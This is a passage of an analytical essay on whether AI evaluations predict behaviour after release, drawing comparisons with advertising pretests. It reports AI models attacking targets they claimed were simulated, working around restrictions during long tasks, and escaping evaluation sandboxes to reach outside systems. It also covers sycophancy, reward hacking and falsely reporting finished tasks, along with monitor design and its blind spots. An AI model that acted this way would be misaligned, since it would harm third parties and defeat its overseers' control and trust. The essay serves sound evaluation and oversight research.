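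*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* therefore separates two beliefs that a single figure for evaluation awareness would combine. A test may overestimate the danger if a model attacks more freely than it would in real use because it thinks its targets are simulated, and may underestimate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its alignment. Models often called the same services real at one point in a transcript and simulated at another, so even the separate counts are hard to interpret.

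A developer could use the first belief to excuse almost any bad result by arguing that the model knew nobody would get hurt. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its claim that the targets were simulated may therefore have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

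### A dispute over election answers

A test can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to recognition. In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated, and that the rate for Claude was one in three.

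Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude, so some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day could settle this, if there were enough questions. If Claude's error rate were 33% through the developer interface and 25% on the web, separate samples of about 500 questions each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

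Even if Anthropic is right, the difference might not matter much to a voter, because an error rate of 25% would still be poor. The developer interface is also part of real use, since a person who asks about voting in another company's product may get an answer from Claude without the safeguards in Anthropic's own app. The test should have had separate results for the two settings because each has different users.

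### Whether more realism predicts better

Greater realism can make a test dangerous. Internet access made AISI's hacking exercise more like real work, but it also allowed Mythos 5 to reach people outside the exercise. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Evaluators who want to see what a model does when it has a chance to cause harm will usually have to fake part of the setting and accept the risk that the model may detect this.

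A test conversation can look real to a model and still produce an inaccurate forecast, because it may lack the conditions that lead the model to misbehave. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 showed almost as little awareness of being tested in simulated conversations as in real ones. Yet the same general method underestimated GPT-5.4's calculator hacking by a factor of 21, probably because the replay ran the model through different software.

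A test designer might naturally leave out the conditions that lead an agent to misbehave. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often have this effect. When they simulated coding sessions, they therefore gave the tool simulator the original session, partly so that it could reproduce lost connections and brief service outages. A simulator whose tools always worked might look just as plausible but produce too low a forecast of misbehaviour.

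## Whether the people and requests tested resemble those that arrive later

A realistic test can still give a bad forecast if it samples the wrong people or the wrong requests. A soup company may test a commercial on people who buy soup every week and then air it to many who don't. A developer may test a chatbot on short questions and then release it to users who start giving it long tasks. The same people can also change their habits, as when viewers tire of a commercial or users learn what a model is good at. These problems need different remedies, since recruiting a better sample of people won't help a developer whose users have moved on to new tasks.

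### Recruited viewers and the television audience

In the ARF project, most respondents already used the type of product in the commercial. That makes sense for an established brand, because one commercial will seldom persuade someone who never buys soup to start. It makes less sense for a brand that hopes to attract new customers, since the sample leaves them out.

On-air tests come closer to the real audience than off-air tests because respondents watch an ordinary programme at home, but they did worse in the ARF project. Bergkvist reports that Haley and Baldinger blamed the programmes and the difficulty of controlling what kinds of people were in the on-air samples.

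Suppose two commercials for a brand are equally good, and after seeing either one, 30% of the brand's regular buyers and 10% of other people choose the brand. If half of the first commercial's viewers are regular buyers, it scores 20%. If only 30% of the second's are, it scores 16%. The first scores higher only because more of its viewers were regular buyers. When choosing between two commercials, it may therefore matter more that the two samples resemble each other than that either resembles the national audience.

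Location causes a similar problem. Gallup & Robinson found that scores for the same commercial varied from market to market, but some variation of this kind is due to chance. If 20% of viewers in every city would remember the commercial and a firm interviews 100 people in each, the scores in two cities will still differ by six points or more about a third of the time.

Interviewing more people reduces that error but not the error caused by real differences between cities. If cities' true scores typically lie four points from the national average, the average of four randomly chosen cities will typically be off by two points, however many people the firm interviews in each. Testing in eight cities would cut this to 1.4 points. An advertiser comparing two commercials can avoid much of this error by testing both in the same four cities, as long as a city that responds unusually well to one also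 responds unusually well to the other.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

OpenAI can reduce the difference between the users it tests on and those who arrive later by replaying its users' recent conversations, but outside researchers don't have those conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in it received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

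Researchers at OpenAI used older material for a deployment simulation. They replayed about 100,000 random WildChat conversations with newer models and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates in production traffic.

OpenAI published this work as a blog post by Sheahan and Carroll and as part of the paper by Williams and colleagues. The two cover different sets of models, so their figures differ. An error of 2 in the table means a forecast was twice or half the real rate.

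| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error with WildChat | 2.44 | About 1.86 times the error with the model's own conversations |
| Mean error with recent private conversations | 1.75 | – |
| Misaligned behaviour, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Misaligned behaviour, grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |
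| Agent-related categories | – | Errors about 37 times as large as in other categories |

If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with the paper's average error would be about 24 or 4 using WildChat, and about 18 or 6 using recent private conversations. Private data is clearly better (p = 0.00014), but WildChat did well for a collection of chats two to three years old. The blog post's ratio of 1.86 comes from a harder comparison, because a developer can replay a model's own conversations only after releasing it.

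WildChat was less useful for ranking models. In the paper, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, about as often as the ARF's off-air tests identified the better-selling commercial. An outside auditor could use it to look for large problems, but should not rely on it to confirm a small improvement.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and seeing that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error only modestly in both versions, and in the paper the increase was not statistically significant. But in the blog post, the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled, presumably because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing them.

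The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with AI agents:

- falsely claiming to have finished a task
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The factor of 37 probably reflects a few very large errors, since 95% of all the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11. These six make up most of the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, whose average error was only a factor of 3.6, so the two averages can't have been calculated in the same way. But the weakness is real, because a second measure that allows for chance in rare events also found significantly larger errors in the agent-related categories.

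In about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations sampled, the user sent at most two messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting. Forecasts from such a sample can be wrong even if the model behaves the same way in testing and production. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary replies and 50 of every 100,000 agent tasks. If agent tasks are 1% of the old sample, the forecast is about 1.5 per 100,000. If they are 20% of current traffic, the real rate is 10.8 per 100,000.

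Giving agent tasks more weight would probably not correct the forecast, even if the evaluator knew their current share. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only 1,000 agent tasks, with an expected 0.5 failures among them. The evaluator would most likely see none, and reweighting cannot recover a failure rate from zero failures. The evaluator would need new conversations with more agent tasks.

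Old requests can still reveal new behaviour. People wrote the WildChat messages before calculator hacking existed, yet GPT-5.1 engaged in it about as often on those conversations as it did in production.

The age of WildChat may also matter less than it seems. The average error for misaligned behaviour is 2.5 without o3 and GPT-5 and 3.6 with them. If the paper and the blog post averaged their errors in the same way, those two models had an average error of more than 5, even though they are the oldest in the study and so the closest in time to WildChat. The paper and the post may differ in other ways, but this is a reason to doubt that newer conversations alone would fix the forecasts.

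WildChat combines several causes of audience shift. People who agree to publish their chats may differ from other users, their requests were different from today's, and regular users have since had years to learn to use chatbots. OpenAI could partly separate these causes by making forecasts from recent private conversations that match WildChat's in topic and length. If those forecasts were as poor as WildChat's, the requests would be the main problem. If they stayed accurate, the more likely cause would be the people or changes in how they write.

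Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This surprised Sheahan and Carroll, because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in unusual situations, while WildChat consists of ordinary chats.

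They suggest that both methods may mainly measure common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about when to refuse. The models' ages could also contribute to the agreement. If newer models are generally better behaved, almost any two sensible tests will rank them similarly. The two methods agree with each other, but nobody compared the other companies' scores with their production traffic.

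### Medical advice in users' hands

Medical benchmarks typically give a model a complete description of a case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that this skips the stage where patients work out what to say. A person at home may mention a headache but not the stiff neck that suggests it is dangerous.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

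The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's 47% in the table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

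| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot did significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better on actions. A company that looked only at the first row might expect its chatbot to double people's success at naming a condition.

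In the chat records, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. Much of this drop came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

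The second loss was larger. Participants left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, judging by the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition and the share of answers that named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

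Bean and colleagues also tested the models without users, on 236 questions about the same conditions selected from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not solve the problem either. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Real people were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did better. The two groups' results were weakly related for choosing an action, where a ten-point rise among simulated patients went with a rise of two to three points among real people. The simulated patients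 were also too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

Participants in the trial were paid to act out symptoms they did not have. People with a real and frightening headache might describe it better, or they might panic. The models tested are also long out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better.

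*SymptomAI*, a later Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of this question. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users who reported their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation. The other four, designed to draw out more information, were on average about 28% more accurate at including the user's diagnosis among five suggestions. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions taught to doctors or chose its own.

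Accuracy could be checked only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, fewer than one in ten. Breda and colleagues found that this group resembled the other participants in age, gender and weight, but people who see a doctor may still have clearer or more serious symptoms.

This study also includes one of the few direct checks of whether results hold for a different group of people. Fitbit users may be unlike the general public, so Breda and colleagues collected symptoms and diagnoses from 1,509 members of a general US panel. The panel's illnesses were distributed quite differently, yet accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% for Fitbit users. The Fitbit sample slightly overstated the system's accuracy, but the difference is small compared with the losses in Bean and colleagues' trial.

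Breda and colleagues attribute those losses largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. Better interviews should help with that, but in Bean and colleagues' data, more of the losses occurred after the model had given a correct answer. The Google study can't show whether newer chatbots have fixed this second problem, because it scored the chatbot's suggestions, not what people believed or did afterwards, and it had no comparison group without AI.

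A Chinese trial is better suited to the question. It compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with DeepSeek alone, and with doctors, according to Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, completed the trial in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. The results would show whether people can make use of a newer model's knowledge.

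### Viewers who tire and users who learn

A commercial's effect may fade during a long campaign because many viewers see it far more often than people do in a pretest. Advertisers call this wear-out.

Even if viewers don't get bored, a commercial can persuade fewer people with each showing because fewer are left to persuade. Suppose each showing persuades 5% of the viewers not yet persuaded. The first showing persuades 5% of the audience, but the tenth persuades only 3.2%. A pretest on new viewers would correctly measure the effect of the first showing but overstate that of the tenth by more than half.

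Several field experiments that Bergkvist reviews are consistent with wear-out. Aaker and Carman reported in 1982 that in 10 of 11 experiments, advertisers could cut their advertising without losing sales. Blair found in 1987 that extra advertising raised sales in only 6 of 20 cases. Neither result proves that viewers had tired of the commercials. The commercials may never have worked, or the effect of earlier advertising may have lasted through the cuts.

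A 1989 study by Eastlack and Rao is more suggestive. Changing the amount of advertising had little effect on sales, but changing the message or the choice of media often increased them quickly and substantially. This would be expected if the audience had stopped responding to the old campaign. But the increase could also have come from reaching new people through the new media, or from a better message.

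Over time, people who use an AI model may learn to give clearer instructions, or grow confident enough to hand over riskier tasks. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 could not have detected much of this, because Williams and colleagues measured the model's behaviour from one to three weeks after release. They also note that replaying a single reply may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other during a conversation.

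The best-known example of a result that soon went out of date comes from software development. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmer Simon Willison reported at the time that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had made them faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. The returning developers may have benefited from experience, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could easily explain the difference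 between the groups.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the comparison failed because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which the trial required for some tasks. The developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore more likely to be missing from the data.

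Selection of this kind can hide a large effect. If AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time when the tasks are equally long. But if developers withhold every task that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in METR's data. AI made developers 6% faster across all tasks and 12% faster on those they had expected it to shorten substantially. METR concluded that AI tools probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but could not establish from the trial by how much.

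In a later survey, published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, within the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the first trial showed that developers could badly misjudge their own speed, and METR's staff, who knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

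Between METR's two trials, the tools improved, the developers gained experience, and the mix of tasks changed, so METR can't tell from the results how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of experience, METR would have had to keep some developers on the early-2025 tools and give them similar tasks again months later, which few developers would now agree to.

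## Failures found after evaluation, and the responses to them

OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong, but the company was at least measuring that behaviour. In two other cases that OpenAI has described in detail, its evaluations did not measure the behaviour that caused the trouble. ChatGPT users encountered the first behaviour in April 2025, and OpenAI's staff encountered the second in 2026.

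### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of check.

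| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers found it slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

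None of the evaluations before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The testers who had doubts did not identify the problem as sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

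The A/B test was realistic, since real users brought their own requests to the new model. Its weakness was that it measured whether users liked the replies. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

The A/B test was also too similar to the training, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update had added these ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable and, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better for the user.

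OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. That helps explain the model's behaviour but not why the tests missed it, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined update. A better explanation is that the way people used ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI had noticed people asking it for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, but had not made this a main focus of its safety work.

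After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test, improve its offline and A/B tests, check models more thoroughly against its published rules for their behaviour, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

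The most debatable change was to give more weight to hands-on testing, even when the numbers look good. The testers were right about this update, but one correct warning is little evidence of how accurate they are, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 30% of the rest. Blocking all 33 updates they feel uneasy about would stop six faulty ones and hold back 27 good ones, which could still be worthwhile if faulty updates do enough harm.

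### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods and that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model after finding this behavior, which its existing evaluations had not revealed.

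Evaluations designed for short tasks can miss such behaviour simply because they end too soon. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of doing something unacceptable at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it does so at least once in a task of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This is 0.2% for a task of 20 steps and 39% for one of 5,000. The real difference may be larger, because a model that keeps trying after a setback encounters situations that a short test never reaches. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the risk at each step may rise as the task goes on.

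Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor reviews the whole course of a task, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

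OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and notes that a replayed model will not always repeat what it did the first time. Because the replay used incidents of the kind that had prompted the safeguards, it could show that they would now catch those failures, but it was a much weaker test of whether they would catch new ones.

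OpenAI then restored limited internal access under the new monitoring. Several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model had been used. If *n* independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. That is 1% after 300 sessions and 0.1% after 3,000. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, and its report would not include failures that the monitor didn't detect.

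OpenAI says, in a single sentence, that when models improved on the evaluations built from incidents, they also behaved more safely in production. If so, these evaluations have predictive validity, which the earlier ones lacked for this kind of failure. But OpenAI publishes no scores or incident rates to support the statement. It also introduced the monitor and the new user controls at about the same time, and either could have reduced the number of incidents. Separating the effects would require several versions of the model, each with a score on the new evaluations and a rate of attempted misbehaviour under the same monitoring.

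### What case reports leave out

Cases like these show that an evaluation can miss a serious problem, but not how often this happens. When an evaluation catches a problem, the developer usually fixes the model before release, and the public may never hear of it. Suppose one company prepares 20 faulty updates and catches 18, while another prepares two and catches neither. Each has two public failures, although the first company's tests caught 90% of its faulty updates and the second's caught none.

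Someone also has to notice a failure before it can be reported. OpenAI found the long-running model's misbehaviour because it was monitoring the model. A company that watched less closely would have had less to report, so a longer list of incidents may reflect better monitoring rather than worse evaluations. OpenAI also wrote both accounts and chose what to include. It was frank about its mistakes, but outsiders can't check how good the offline evaluations looked or how strongly the testers objected.

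Some well-known incidents happened during evaluations, not after them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also reported tests in which a model escaped its test environment. In these cases the evaluators failed to contain the test. Such incidents can't show that an evaluation's result was a poor forecast, and they may have given the developers a warning they would otherwise have missed.

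### Staged release

Both OpenAI accounts recommend gradually exposing a model to real use. In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access, looks for problems, and expands access only if the results are good. This limits the harm from a failure that the evaluations missed and makes it easier to withdraw the model.

A small first stage will often miss rare failures. If a model fails seriously in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 20,000 has only an 18% chance of including such a failure. A full release with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 of these failures a day. The first users may also differ from later ones, particularly if they volunteer, as in the alpha test that OpenAI proposed.

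OpenAI also released the GPT-4o update in stages, trying it on a small number of users before everyone received it. The trial failed to stop the update because OpenAI was looking at overall approval and usage, whereas with the long-running model it looked at what the model did. More stages would have achieved little if OpenAI had judged each one by users' ratings.

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls access to it. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o within about a day because it runs ChatGPT. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take the copies back. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models therefore lists delaying downloads as an example of staged access, along with starting with vetted users and expanding access as monitoring results come in.

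### Monitoring and published forecasts

Monitoring a released model works best if it can find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models as judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy, then assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and deliver results later, which it could not do. In another, it answered an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro without checking what the user wanted, and the macro deleted entire rows of data.

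Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for violations, but searching only there would miss most of them. If moods worsen in 10% of conversations and exactly double the violation rate applies, those conversations make up only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of all conversations with a violation.

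The method also has a blind spot that matters after the GPT-4o release. Because it begins with a drop in the user's mood, it might catch a sycophantic reply that fuels the user's anger but would probably miss one that pleases them. Sheahan notes that the judges sometimes found problems the user had not noticed, so the method doesn't rely entirely on complaints. But a developer looking for flattery would also need to sample happy conversations.

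As a check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. Their findings matched differences that OpenAI and users had already described, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. More capable judges also did better on conversations with known problems. These results suggest that the judges can recognise familiar faults, but the results can't show what share of unfamiliar faults the judges find.

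Forecasts like those OpenAI has published since GPT-5.4 make misses easier to see, because OpenAI can check them against real traffic after release. The method behind them might have helped with the GPT-4o update. Replaying old conversations with the new model would have produced its sycophantic replies before launch, and a grading model's assessment, unlike the A/B test's results, would not have depended on whether users enjoyed them. But the grader would still have needed to recognise flattery as a fault, and OpenAI has not reported trying this.

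### What outside auditors will check

Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with annual audits from 2028. Similar laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license organisations to carry out audits, and that Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

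The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks and summarise the results when they release a model. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. These rules are stricter than anything in PACT for companies that sell advertising pretests.

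The audit requirement does not oblige auditors to check whether a developer's evaluations predicted what its models later did. A developer could use an evaluation with no predictive validity, publish the results on time and pass. However, the act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a developer promised in its framework to compare forecasts with outcomes, the auditor would have to check that it had done so.

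The act would produce some of the data for a wider comparison. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual report, due from 2029, will combine them and remove names. The public will therefore be unable to match the assessments of particular models with incidents. State officials will have both, though the act doesn't require them to compare the two. The sycophancy release would probably not have counted as an incident, because the definition covers only events such as deaths, injuries and certain losses of control over a model.

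The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Mascellino reports that the accord calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

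The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. An auditor assessing whether controls work could reasonably check how well past evaluations predicted behaviour, but the accord doesn't require it. The companies could add this check to their standards.

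A federal task force has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such reports would add to the record of failures, but officials would need the earlier evaluation results to learn whether anyone could have predicted those failures.

According to Newsday, an executive order of June 2026 set up another federal programme, in which the government reviews the most advanced models for national security risks before release. The reviews are voluntary and last up to a month. The administration finished the framework for the reviews by August, but Semafor reported that the administration would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document. In September a coalition asked the president to publish it, in a letter released by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Without the text, the public could not tell what evidence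 the reviews required.

### The nearest thing to a validity rule

The European Union comes closest to requiring evidence that evaluations predict how models behave after release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must ensure that their evaluations have external validity, which usually means that the results hold outside the test. They must also test the model with the tools and software it is expected to have in real use, and try to prevent it from deceiving its evaluators.

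When signatories to the code decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment. The code's examples of this uncertainty include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For instance, if a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 10 per 100,000, and real rates have been as much as twice its forecasts, it should release the model only if the forecast is below 5 per 100,000.

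That is a weaker requirement than proving that evaluations predict behaviour. The code doesn't require developers to keep a record of past forecasts, publish it or reach any particular accuracy. It also concerns large-scale risks such as biological attacks and loss of control over a model, for which there are few outcomes to compare with forecasts. A developer would have to use its record of forecasting more common misbehaviour, which might not apply to catastrophes.

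One of the code's exemptions depends on tests being predictive. Signatories can skip outside evaluation of a risk if a new model is similarly safe to one that has already completed the process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The GPT-4o update shows how this could go wrong. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and it did not know that the update had made the model more sycophantic, although sycophancy may fall outside the code's main risks.

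Outside evaluators also lack the kind of access they need to check forecasts. The code gives them the released model, its written reasoning where available, and a version with fewer safeguards. They can run more tests with these, but they would need users' private conversations to find out whether earlier tests had predicted real behaviour, and OpenAI says developers usually can't share those. The Illinois act suggests a partial solution. It lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises, keep it confidential and not copy it. An auditor could check forecasts against anonymised conversations under the same conditions, but the act guarantees access only to what the auditor needs to check compliance.

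## What can be carried over from ads to AI models

The percentages from advertising studies don't apply to AI models. If a pretest picks the better-selling soup commercial 63% of the time, nobody can infer how often an AI evaluation will pick the safer model. Measurement theory does carry over. This branch of statistics covers how random error, selection and missing data change the apparent link between a score and an outcome, and its formulas are the same for persuasion scores and rates of misbehaviour.

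### Noise in the score and in the outcome

Random error in pretest scores weakens their correlation with sales, as in the comparison of on-air and theatre tests. Random error in the sales figures weakens it too, so the full formula for this effect, which statisticians call attenuation, includes both reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

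If a pretest's true correlation with sales effects is 0.6, and reliability is 0.8 for its scores and 0.3 for the sales estimates, a researcher will observe a correlation of only 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.29. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, the pretest will agree with the sales estimates about which of two commercials sells more in about 60% of pairs, but it will pick the one that really sells more 68% of the time. Errors in the pretest scores make the pretest less useful because the advertiser has to choose with those scores, but errors in the researcher's sales estimates don't, because the advertiser earns money from real sales.

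A reliability as low as 0.3 is realistic for sales. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or earned 70%. The intervals are this wide mainly because purchases vary so much from person to person, commonly with a standard deviation ten times the mean.

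If customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, an experiment with 220,000 people in each group estimates a commercial's effect with a standard error of about 3% of average sales. If the real effects of different commercials have a standard deviation of 2%, the reliability of the results (the share of their variation that comes from real differences) is 2² / (2² + 3²) ≈ 0.31. Many real effects are small. The corrected estimates of Korkames and colleagues generally imply that 10% more advertising raises sales by between 0.03% and 1%.

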